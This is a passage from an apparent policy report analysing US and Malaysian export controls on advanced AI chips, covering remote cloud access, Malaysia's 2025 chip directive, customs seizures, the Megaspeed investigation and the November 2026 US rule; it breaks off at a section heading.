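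The earlier record mostly weighs against the broad reading, under which every chip bought to serve a Chinese customer already needed a license. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a cloud customer uses the chips without receiving them. BIS relied on the same distinction in 2009. If the broad reading were correct, BIS would also have had no reason in its May 2025 guidance to single out training that could support weapons or military intelligence.

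The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again did not assert the broad reading when it explained the headquarters test on 31 May 2026. Its guidance also used the word "for", but discussed Chinese companies' entities abroad, not their cloud providers. BIS told genuine data-center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had.

The wording of the November rule also suggests that past rentals were legal. BIS calls the control "new", and an extension normally covers something that the original did not. The 90-day demand could imply that existing services were never properly authorized. But a data center that keeps serving the same customer is not shipping anything or changing the use of its chips, so under the 2009 reasoning it needs no license. That may be why BIS threatens to restrict future supplies but does not mention penalties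 for past service.

The government's best argument would depend on the facts of a particular deal. The 2009 letter covered a service, not a lease that puts identifiable machines under the customer's control. If a Chinese customer paid for the racks in advance, chose the equipment, sent its own staff into the building and kept everyone else out, BIS could argue that the neocloud had in substance handed over the chips. Aolani denies that customers have any claim over its chips, but its contract with ByteDance is not public, so outsiders cannot check how much control ByteDance has.

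The preamble's authorship also matters, because BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A court would probably give the preamble little weight as a guide to what the older regulations meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the new reading unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one. A neocloud that BIS tried to punish for rentals before November 2026 could cite 17 years of published opinions, but it would have to show that its contract fit them.

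## What do Malaysia's rules on AI chip shipments require?

Malaysia controls advanced AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. A July 2025 directive requires shippers to notify MITI at least 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that the chips will help someone build weapons of mass destruction. MITI, however, tells shippers that they always need a permit. Neither the directive nor the permit requirement covers chips that a company imports and keeps in Malaysia, so they did not block the Aolani plan.

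The US government had been pressing Malaysia for months. In March 2025, then trade minister Zafrul Aziz told the Financial Times that US officials wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure the servers reached the right data centers. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. The United States wanted to stop China from getting Nvidia's chips through such countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

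MITI announced its own controls on 14 July, about a week after those reports (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). MITI said the controls were meant to close gaps in its rules. The Associated Press later wrote that Malaysia had acted under US pressure (*Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, Fortune, 2026). The US government did not issue the drafted restrictions that year. Malaysia's controls may have helped to hold them off, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

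Zafrul said the Americans had asked Malaysia to monitor chips entering the country, but MITI's directive controls chips leaving it.

### A law about weapons

Malaysia's main export control law is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Parliament passed to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It mainly covers goods that the trade minister has put on the Strategic Items List. Anyone exporting a listed item needs a permit, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

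Section 12 of the act is a catch-all control, which covers goods that are not on the control list, because no list can include everything that a weapons program might use. Under the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the version that went to Parliament, an exporter has to give notice at least 30 days ahead if it knows or has reason to believe that an unlisted item may be used for a "restricted activity", or if the authorities have informed it of such a use. The authorities then decide whether the export may go ahead, and they can require a permit.

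A restricted activity is anything that supports the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. Taking part in transactions with people who do such things also counts. That could arguably include selling chips for an ordinary chatbot to a Chinese technology company that also works for a missile maker.

MITI had used section 12 before, in a December 2024 directive on ball bearings that appears in its *Announcements* (2025). The directive on AI chips copies the key sentence of that earlier directive almost word for word.

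MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires shippers to notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat, MITI's permit office, if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that a covered chip is intended for a restricted activity. The requirement covers anyone who intends to export, transship or bring the chip in transit. If MITI allows the shipment, the shipper applies for a permit. The application must include a reexport license from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.

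Transshipment means moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to a destination abroad. Transit is broader and includes goods that stay on the same aircraft while it stops in Malaysia. MITI says that the rule also covers free zones, where customs duties do not apply.

The duty applies to freight forwarders and other intermediaries as well as the owner of the chips. MITI addressed the directive to these intermediaries too, and told them that it creates "a legal liability" for them. In October 2025, MITI and the US State Department's export control program held a one-day workshop on the directive for 40 people from the industry. Involving forwarders makes sense because they handle the paperwork for many shippers and may notice when a company that claims to run a data center doesn't have one.

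### Which chips does the directive cover?

MITI measures chips by TPP, the same number that BIS uses. It also uses performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimeters. Density matters because a manufacturer could otherwise stay under the limit by making many small, efficient chips and joining them together. A chip is covered if it meets any of these four tests:

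| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 and the B200 are far above the first threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so a powerful gaming card can still be covered. Servers and other equipment containing a covered chip have their own code, 4U090, so exporting a finished machine instead of loose chips does not avoid the rule.

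The match with US law is deliberate. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that MITI's main category, 3U090, mirrors the American 3A090. Exporters can therefore usually rely on the classification that Nvidia has already made for BIS.

MITI's announcement referred to chips "of US origin", but the directive has no such limit. The law firms Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim, the latter in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), both conclude that it applies to chips from any country. Huawei's Ascend 910C is well above the 4,800 threshold, so a company moving Huawei servers out of Malaysia would also have to consider the directive, even though US officials are not worried about China obtaining Huawei chips.

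### Does every shipment need a permit?

MITI and the lawyers differ on what the rules require. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the statement released with the directive, MITI announced that "all" shipments of these chips were subject to a permit, but in the next sentence it described section 12 as applying when the shipper knows or suspects misuse. If section 12 requires notice only for suspicious shipments, it is hard to see how all shipments need a permit.

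Rahmat Lim wrote in August 2025 that, on a plain reading, the directive does not require notice from a shipper who neither knows nor has grounds to suspect that the chips will be used in weapons of mass destruction. The firm added that MITI might still ask for notice in every case. The sales that matter most to the United States are those to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Baker McKenzie thought it unclear how closely MITI would examine these sales, because the law depends on a link to weapons of mass destruction.

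MITI's instructions to shippers follow the broad reading. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* requires a shipper to fill in an assessment form whenever its product meets the technical thresholds, or when it can't tell whether the product does. The form includes questions about military users and sanctions, but the shipper must send it even if it has no suspicions. In November 2026, the ministry repeated that companies need a permit before sending high-performance US chips out of or through Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

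There is a legal argument for MITI's position. Section 12 also applies when the authorities have informed the shipper that an item may be misused, and the directive opens by notifying all exporters about chips "that may be used in a restricted activity". That notice may count as informing every exporter, in which case section 12 would apply even to exporters who have no suspicion of their own.

The argument that the chip directive requires notice of every shipment is weak, because MITI used clearer wording in another directive a month later. In MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), which covers goods useful for nuclear programs and missiles, the Controller expressly "informs" traders that the listed items may be used in a restricted activity. The chip directive mentions only knowledge and suspicion when it sets out who must give notice. The directive on ball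 bearings uses the same wording, so if that wording required notice of every chip shipment, it would also require notice of every shipment of those bearings.

The lawyers' reading therefore fits the text better. But a company would be unwise to rely on it, since customs officers follow MITI and can hold a shipment for weeks during a dispute. Sending the form is little trouble by comparison. The difference between the two readings would matter mainly in court, if prosecutors charged a company that had declared its chips honestly and had no reason to suspect a weapons program, but hadn't asked for a permit.

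### Sending a server out of Johor

Suppose a company in Johor has booked a flight on 31 March to send a server with eight H100s to a customer in Jakarta.

The company first checks the chip's TPP. The H100's is over 4,800, so the server falls under 4U090. The company then checks its customer. MITI tells shippers to watch for large orders involving new or unknown companies, shell companies, free-zone deliveries with no clear onward destination, and orders for more chips than a data center appears to need.

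Next the company fills in the assessment form, giving the chip's model, maker and country of origin, the number of units, the user's name and address, what the user will do with the server, and the route and carrier. The company must email the form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat by 1 March, 30 days before the flight. The secretariat replies by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit.

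If US law requires a reexport license for the shipment, the company applies for one, and it would be sensible to start well before 1 March. The directive requires a reexport license without exception, so it is unclear how a company should comply when US law does not require one. The guideline is more practical because it requires the US license only "if applicable".

If the customer is in Shenzhen, the company needs a US license because the server is going to China, and without that license it cannot submit a complete application to MITI. For the United States, this is probably the most useful part of the directive. MITI says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it comes close to doing so by asking for the US license. A Malaysian customs officer who finds the server at the airport can stop it for lack of a Malaysian permit, without applying US law.

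If the company instead sells the server to a customer in Selangor, the Malaysian directive doesn't require it to notify MITI, because the server stays in Malaysia. The same is true if the buyer is ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary, although US law would require a BIS license for that sale under the headquarters test.

A data center with tens of thousands of chips will have regular failures, and sending a faulty server to a workshop in Taiwan for repair also counts as an export. Companies with an approved internal compliance program can apply for one permit covering several shipments, though MITI decides case by case.

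### How heavy are the penalties?

A person who breaks the notice rule on purpose faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.4 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. Someone who breaks it without intent or knowledge faces up to half of those amounts. The 2010 bill set these sums as minimums, but MITI's guideline now lists them as maximums.

RM20 million is about $4.9 million, roughly the price of a single NVL72 rack in the ByteDance report. For a company moving hundreds of racks, the fine alone would be a modest business expense. Prison is a stronger deterrent, as is the risk that officers will seize the goods. A court can also bar an offender from holding permits. A false description on a customs form is a separate offense under the Customs Act 1967.

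### What does the directive leave out?

Importing AI chips into Malaysia requires no permit or license, MITI confirmed in November 2026. A neocloud therefore did not have to tell the Strategic Trade Secretariat how many chips it was bringing in or who would use them. This gap later hurt Malaysia's own enforcement. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Johari, the current trade minister, said the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers.

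It also makes diversion harder to detect. If officials do not know that 100 servers arrived at a data center, they cannot easily notice that only 60 are still there. The permit system catches shipments that exporters declare honestly or that officials inspect, but someone who labels servers as computer parts will not notify MITI.

The directive does not cover remote use either. A server in Johor is not exported, transshipped or in transit when engineers in Beijing log in to it. Aolani could import all 500 racks and rent them to ByteDance for years without notifying MITI. The directive would apply only if Aolani wanted to move a rack abroad.

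The Strategic Trade Act is a little broader. In the 2010 bill, exporting includes transmitting technology electronically to another country, and technology includes software and data for designing or making another item. The bill also forbids technical assistance intended for a restricted activity. If a neocloud in Johor knew that its customer was designing a missile and helped with the work, prosecutors might have a case. But the chip directive lists only chips and equipment containing them, not trained models or computing time. Training a chatbot or a video generator also has little to do with missile design.

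The directive does not limit Chinese companies' use of Malaysian data centers, and people who cite it as a limit are mistaken. The omission is reasonable for a law about weapons of mass destruction. It also suited Malaysia, which was trying to attract data centers and had little reason to question their customers.

### What has changed since July 2025?

When MITI issued the directive, it said it was still reviewing whether to add US AI chips to the Strategic Items List. Listing them would settle the argument about permits, because a listed item needs a permit whether or not anyone suspects misuse. A year later, in a notice to the World Trade Organization dated 17 July 2026, Malaysia still described AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods", according to WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* shows that the latest amendment to the list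 took effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. Baker McKenzie still advises exporters to check the list, since some chips may already fall under one of its older categories.

In its notice to the WTO, Malaysia describes the control as "non-automatic licensing", meaning that officials can refuse an application. It justifies the control on grounds of security and of protecting life and health, and cites a 2004 United Nations resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It does not list US export controls among its reasons, although they are plainly why it chose these chips and thresholds.

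MITI has also planned a wider reform of the act. In January 2025 it proposed 33 amendments and five new provisions, which it hoped to bring into force on 1 January 2026, according to *Malaysia*, Baker McKenzie's summary of the proposals. Parliament does not appear to have adopted them by early December 2026.

Some of the proposals would help control chips. MITI could update the Strategic Items List by announcement instead of a formal order in the government gazette. Port and civil aviation officials would gain enforcement powers. Inspectors could examine digital records to check whether an item is controlled, and prosecutors could use such records in court more easily. But MITI drew up the package before the chip directive, and the package's main proposals would not require a permit for imports or regulate remote access.

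Customs officers have enforced the permit rule at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers that had passed through the airport's free zone without permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). They seized another 30 in October. Officials said the shippers had falsely declared the goods in both cases, so neither seizure shows whether an honest shipper with no suspicions needs a permit. The seizures are also weak evidence of how MITI treats applicants, since these shippers apparently never applied. When the October seizure became public, customs was still investigating and had called in a Malaysian company that handled the shipment.

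### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in October 2025. Signing a trade agreement does not normally bring it into force, so it is premature to treat the agreement's export-control clauses as existing Malaysian obligations, as commentators sometimes do.

The agreement was still unratified in June 2026 (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In July, Johari said the government would assess it properly and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

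The agreement was probably still not in force in early December. Tariff talks with the United States were due to continue into the first quarter of 2027, with Malaysia trying to keep the total rate on its goods at or below 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *Kadar tarif*, 2026). Johari warned that the rate could reach 28%, and Malaysia wanted the United States to consider Malaysia's commitments under the agreement when setting the rate (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). Malaysia was evidently using the agreement as a bargaining point, which it could do whether or not the agreement had legal force.

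The chip directive does not depend on the agreement or the tariff talks. MITI issued it three months before the agreement, under a Malaysian law, and it stays in force until MITI withdraws it. The talks may still affect how strictly MITI applies it. Malaysia is asking Washington for a tariff nine percentage points lower, so it has a good reason not to be seen letting Nvidia servers through its main airport.

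## Have Nvidia chips been diverted to China through Malaysia?

Some probably have, but the public evidence about particular shipments is limited. Malaysian customs officers have found falsely declared AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to loan papers, banned Nvidia racks ended up in Shanghai, though it is unclear how they got there. The biggest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that US authorities have been investigating since 2024. No criminal charges had been reported by late November 2026.

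News reports about Megaspeed tend to give suspicions, documents and findings equal weight. They also conflate diverting chips with renting them out, and some of the best-known claims about the company concern chips that apparently never left Johor.

### The airport seizures

The best physical evidence in Malaysia is the 102 servers that customs officers seized at the airport in June and October 2026. If each held eight chips, as Nvidia's HGX B200 does, the servers held 816 chips in total.

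Officials said the shippers had falsely declared the goods in both seizures. This is evidence of concealment, but it doesn't prove that the servers were going to China. Still, a shipper with a lawful customer would have little reason to lie when an honest declaration requires some paperwork and a month's wait, so diversion of some kind is the most likely explanation.

The June servers had passed through the airport's free zone, where goods often wait on their way to another country. They may never have been meant for a Malaysian data center, in which case inspecting data centers would not have found them.

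### Megaspeed's business in Johor

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Four days is little time to vet a new company, unless Nvidia already knew the people behind it. Poor vetting makes diversion easier, but it isn't evidence that any chips were diverted.

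In Malaysia, Megaspeed works through Speedmatrix, a wholly owned subsidiary with an office in Iskandar Puteri, Johor. Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and runs them in rented data centers, according to a statement by the trade ministry, MITI, reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). It therefore has the same role as Aolani but rents from other companies.

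One of those landlords is apparently the Malaysian group YTL. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor.

If the newspaper is right, Megaspeed was renting chips to Alibaba. Before 19 November 2026, a neocloud could serve Alibaba without a US license on the same conditions that applied to Aolani and ByteDance. The Alibaba connection, which some people cite as proof of smuggling, is weak evidence against it, because chips that Alibaba uses in Johor are not in China. But a company can rent out some of its chips and smuggle others, so the report does not rule out smuggling by Megaspeed.

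If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers would have needed a license under the headquarters test for every advanced chip they sent to Johor, even chips that never left the building. AFP reports, in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026), that the US government blacklisted both Megaspeed and its parent company. Judging by the other names on the list, the parent is probably Swiftdata, another Singapore company. The test is based on the ultimate parent, not intermediate companies, so the result would depend on who ultimately owns Swiftdata.

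The central US allegation is that Megaspeed bought processors from Nvidia, claiming it needed them for data centers in Southeast Asia, and physically diverted them to customers in China.

### What have the investigators done?

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade. The Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline on 17 November 2026, which the website Bot Mutiny summarizes in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, Commerce agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an on-site check and interviewed Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead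 in a criminal investigation.

An on-site check of this kind tests whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the seller's delivery records. A match shows only that the server was there that day. Missing servers are more revealing, although the company may say they are at another site or under repair. Bot Mutiny's summary of the timeline does not give the result of the June check.

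Nvidia's decision to stop selling is modest evidence against Megaspeed, because Nvidia is unlikely to have given up its largest customer in the region lightly. But a careful company might stop selling as soon as federal investigators asked for its records, even if it had found nothing wrong.

Malaysian officials had also visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied. On 13 November 2026, MITI said the visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. The visits could not have established much, because officials lacked proper records of imported chips and the inspectors probably had no reliable count to compare with the servers they saw.

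MITI is now working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix sent any of its imported chips abroad, and whether it did so lawfully. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry was responding to allegations that the firm may have helped deliver restricted chips to China. The ministry had published no conclusion by 25 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). Five days later, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, urged Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its chips, saying Malaysia needed this information to enforce its rules (Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026)).

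The timing may limit what the Malaysian investigation can achieve. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips took effect in mid-July. If Speedmatrix had sent chips to China before the rule took effect, it could have broken US law without breaking the Malaysian rule. Malaysian prosecutors would then need another offense, such as a false customs declaration. A lack of charges in Malaysia would therefore not show that the chips stayed there.

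Singapore investigated Megaspeed in 2025 over possible export control violations. Both the Singaporean and the US investigations were still open on 24 November 2026, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still in talks with the US authorities and did not want companies to use Singapore to get around US controls.

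Megaspeed says that it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls, and that Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also says that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its chip business, but it has hired outside lawyers to investigate them. AFP says the internal investigation covers whether Megaspeed complied with export controls, so the company's assurance that it complies is weaker evidence while the lawyers are still investigating.

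AFP's reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office and found the doors locked and no staff inside. Neighbors said they had seen nobody come or go for months. This is weak evidence of diversion, because Megaspeed had lost its main supplier more than a year earlier, and a neocloud needs few people at head office when its servers run in rented data centers.

### What does the Entity List rule say?

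On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 25 November as document 2026-23999. A Commerce Department official told Reuters that the other six all had some link to Megaspeed.

| Company | Listed under | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The neocloud under investigation |
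| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Probably Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed's subsidiary in Johor |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Connected with a Malaysian data center |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Shares a Johor address with Speedmatrix |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Registered at a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space |

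Suppliers now need a license to send any of the seven companies an item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement covers far more than AI chips, and can include an American network switch or a spare part for a server already running in Johor. The rule does not take away chips the companies already own.

BIS justifies the listing by a "significant risk" that the companies are helping to divert advanced chips or will do so. The legal test, which BIS set out in an earlier Entity List rule of October 2025, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in harmful activities, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS relied on risk here, which doesn't require past diversion, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

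The listing carries some weight as evidence because the law requires specific facts to support it. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, make these decisions together. But the rule does not identify which chips, if any, reached forbidden users or which sites they came from. The law also lets BIS list companies without notice or public comment, so nobody had tested the government's facts in public. A prosecutor would have to prove much more, to a much higher standard.

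Alibaba says that BIS listed Apex by mistake and that Apex never diverted restricted chips. It plans to challenge the decision by legal means. Its denial is compatible with the New York Times report, because using chips in Johor through Speedmatrix would not be diversion. Suppliers already needed a license to sell advanced chips to Apex because its ultimate parent is Chinese. The listing extends that requirement to all other items subject to the EAR and marks Apex itself as a diversion risk.

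The listing came late, but its timing is little indication of how strong the evidence was. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing. In November, after Megaspeed became front-page news, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had still not listed it. He also asked whether Nvidia had been selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies", which is an accusation rather than a finding.

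Investigators had asked for Nvidia's sales records 18 months before the listing, so political pressure explains the timing better than a sudden discovery would. The delay is also not evidence that Megaspeed was innocent.

BIS had to name each subsidiary because it has suspended its rule applying the list to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. BIS began the suspension in November 2025 and has since extended it to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Until then, a new Megaspeed subsidiary under another name would not automatically be restricted, although a supplier who knew the subsidiary was buying for Megaspeed would still need a license.

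The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that buyers of restricted goods continually switch to new intermediaries, so the Entity List tracks fewer of them if it stops growing. Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months before BIS acted, so anyone using Megaspeed to obtain chips had plenty of time to find another intermediary.

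### Two Malaysian companies or three?

BIS lists three companies under Malaysia, but MITI counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion, leaving out PT Megaspeed International, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026).

MITI says it has no record of PT Megaspeed as a Malaysian entity, or of the company operating or renting space in a Malaysian data center, according to a Thai newspaper report relayed by 蕃新聞. "PT" is the usual abbreviation for a limited company in Indonesia, while Malaysian private companies use "Sdn Bhd". *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) places the seven companies in four countries, including Indonesia. But the rule lists PT Megaspeed at an address in Johor, the same one as Speedmatrix.

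BIS apparently sorted the companies by address and MITI by where they are registered. If so, both counts are correct. The difference doesn't affect suppliers, who need a license to deal with PT Megaspeed wherever it is registered. MITI has also told data centers to avoid all seven companies. The shared address may only be a place to receive mail, but investigators would want to know whether servers sent there were for the Malaysian company or the Indonesian one.

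### The Blackwell racks in Shanghai

The strongest public evidence that banned chips reached people connected with Megaspeed comes from Chinese loan documents. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center linked to Huang.

One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72, the Blackwell Ultra version of the 72-chip rack, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The rack's serial number appeared in documents submitted in November. Bloomberg's reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

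The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Its lender was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips.

These documents are good evidence that the chips are in China. A serial number that matches a real Gigabyte rack is unlikely to be a clerical error, and two borrowers with different lenders described Blackwell equipment at the same place. A borrower could pledge a rack that is somewhere else, but a bank lending $14 million has a strong reason to check. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US license. Unless BIS quietly granted one, which seems very unlikely, someone broke the export rules.

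The size of the loan is odd:

96 million yuan ÷ 72 chips ≈ 1.33 million yuan, or about $194,000, per chip

That is nearly three times the $69,000 per chip in the ByteDance report, and banks normally lend less than the collateral is worth. Either a banned rack sells for a very high price in Shanghai, or Shuoyao also offered the bank something else. A high price would make sense, because a buyer of smuggled chips has to pay several people to take risks, but one loan isn't enough to establish a market price.

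The documents are much weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Shuoyao confirms that it had ties to the company, which it says were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", but does not say who supplied the rack. Megaspeed is also unlikely to have bought the rack directly. Nvidia announced the GB300 in March 2025 and stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, so the company had little or no time to obtain one through approved channels. Megaspeed could have been involved in some other way, or the rack may have come from a different buyer.

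No public information ties the rack to Malaysia. Stan writes that its route into China is unclear, and cites Bloomberg as reporting that sellers often ship smuggled equipment first to a place without restrictions. Malaysia was such a place until November 2026, but so were many other countries. Gigabyte could probably settle much of this by naming its first customer for the rack, but it declined, citing company policy, and said it follows all applicable laws.

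The Shanghai case is a documented diversion to China, with an alleged connection to Megaspeed and no established connection to Malaysia. Commentators who call it proof of a Malaysian smuggling route are assuming that the chips went through Malaysia.

### How large is the diversion?

ChinaTalk's central estimate is that the smuggled chips in China are equivalent to 452,000 H100s. This is very uncertain, since the top of the estimate's range is seven times the bottom. The estimate covers every route into the country and doesn't show what share came through Malaysia.

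The physical cases are tiny by comparison. Suppose that all the servers seized in Kuala Lumpur held B200s, at 2.5 H100 equivalents each, and that the Shanghai rack's chips were about as fast. An H200 counts the same as an H100 on this measure, because the two have the same arithmetic speed:

816 seized chips × 2.5 = 2,040

72 chips in the Shuoyao rack × 2.5 = 180

32 Kezhan servers × 8 H200 chips = 256

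The total is about 2,500, roughly 0.5% of ChinaTalk's central estimate and just over 1% of its lowest. The estimate is therefore based almost entirely on inference. The small number of seizures does not refute it, because smugglers would be expected to get most of their shipments through.

Purchasing records are another way to find smuggled chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that universities on a US blacklist obtained Nvidia chips. Such records help establish that restricted buyers in China can get American chips, but they are less useful for tracing the route, since a university usually buys from a local dealer and may not know where the dealer got the chips.

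Trade figures show that smugglers would have had plenty of servers to divert, but not how many were diverted. Some servers built by Aivres reportedly reached China, but a legitimate building boom could also explain the company's billions of dollars of exports to Southeast Asia.

In its November 2026 rule, BIS named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The judgment is reasonable for Malaysia, given the seizures and the number of chips arriving in a country that did not count them. Like the Entity List rule, though, it describes a risk, and would be equally consistent with a few hundred diverted servers or tens of thousands.

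A reliable figure would require comparing the chips that sellers delivered to Malaysia with the chips still in its data centers. Malaysia cannot do this for past imports without the sellers' help. US investigators could do it more easily for Megaspeed, because they asked Nvidia for its sales records and can look for the same machines in Johor. If the Justice Department charges Megaspeed with smuggling, it will probably have to present this comparison in court.

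## What does the US rule of November 2026 require of Malaysian data centers?

The rule requires suppliers to get a US license in two situations. The first is when they send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient is an American company. The second is when they send the chips anywhere and know that the data center will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. New B200s for Aolani need a license under the first requirement regardless of its customers, and also under the second if ByteDance is going to use them.

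BIS can approve an application under either requirement, so neither is a ban. But its stated reasons for the rule suggest that it would be reluctant to approve a rental as large as the one in the March report.

BIS released the 132-page rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice. The rule is "interim final", which means it takes effect while the public is still commenting on it. Johnson cites a nonprofit's view that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. BIS uses it more freely, including for the AI Diffusion Rule.

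Following an executive order, BIS writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

### Sending chips to Malaysia

BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. A neocloud in Johor that sells its used B200s to a company in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a license.

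The rule also restores older license requirements for three of BIS's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. The new list is much shorter than that of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses almost everywhere. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. This lets BIS respond if smugglers move to a sixth country, but only after someone detects the move.

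A supplier can ship to a data center in Johor without a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transaction. Stan describes the reports as monthly. BIS's headquarters test also makes shipments harder when the parent is Chinese.

The seller's nationality doesn't affect whether a shipment needs a license. Aivres is a Californian company, but it needs a license to ship racks to Aolani because Aolani is headquartered in Singapore. Microsoft can receive the same racks at a neighboring data center without one. The distinction is defensible because US authorities can question and punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because their foreign competitors have to wait for BIS licenses.

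### Serving Chinese customers

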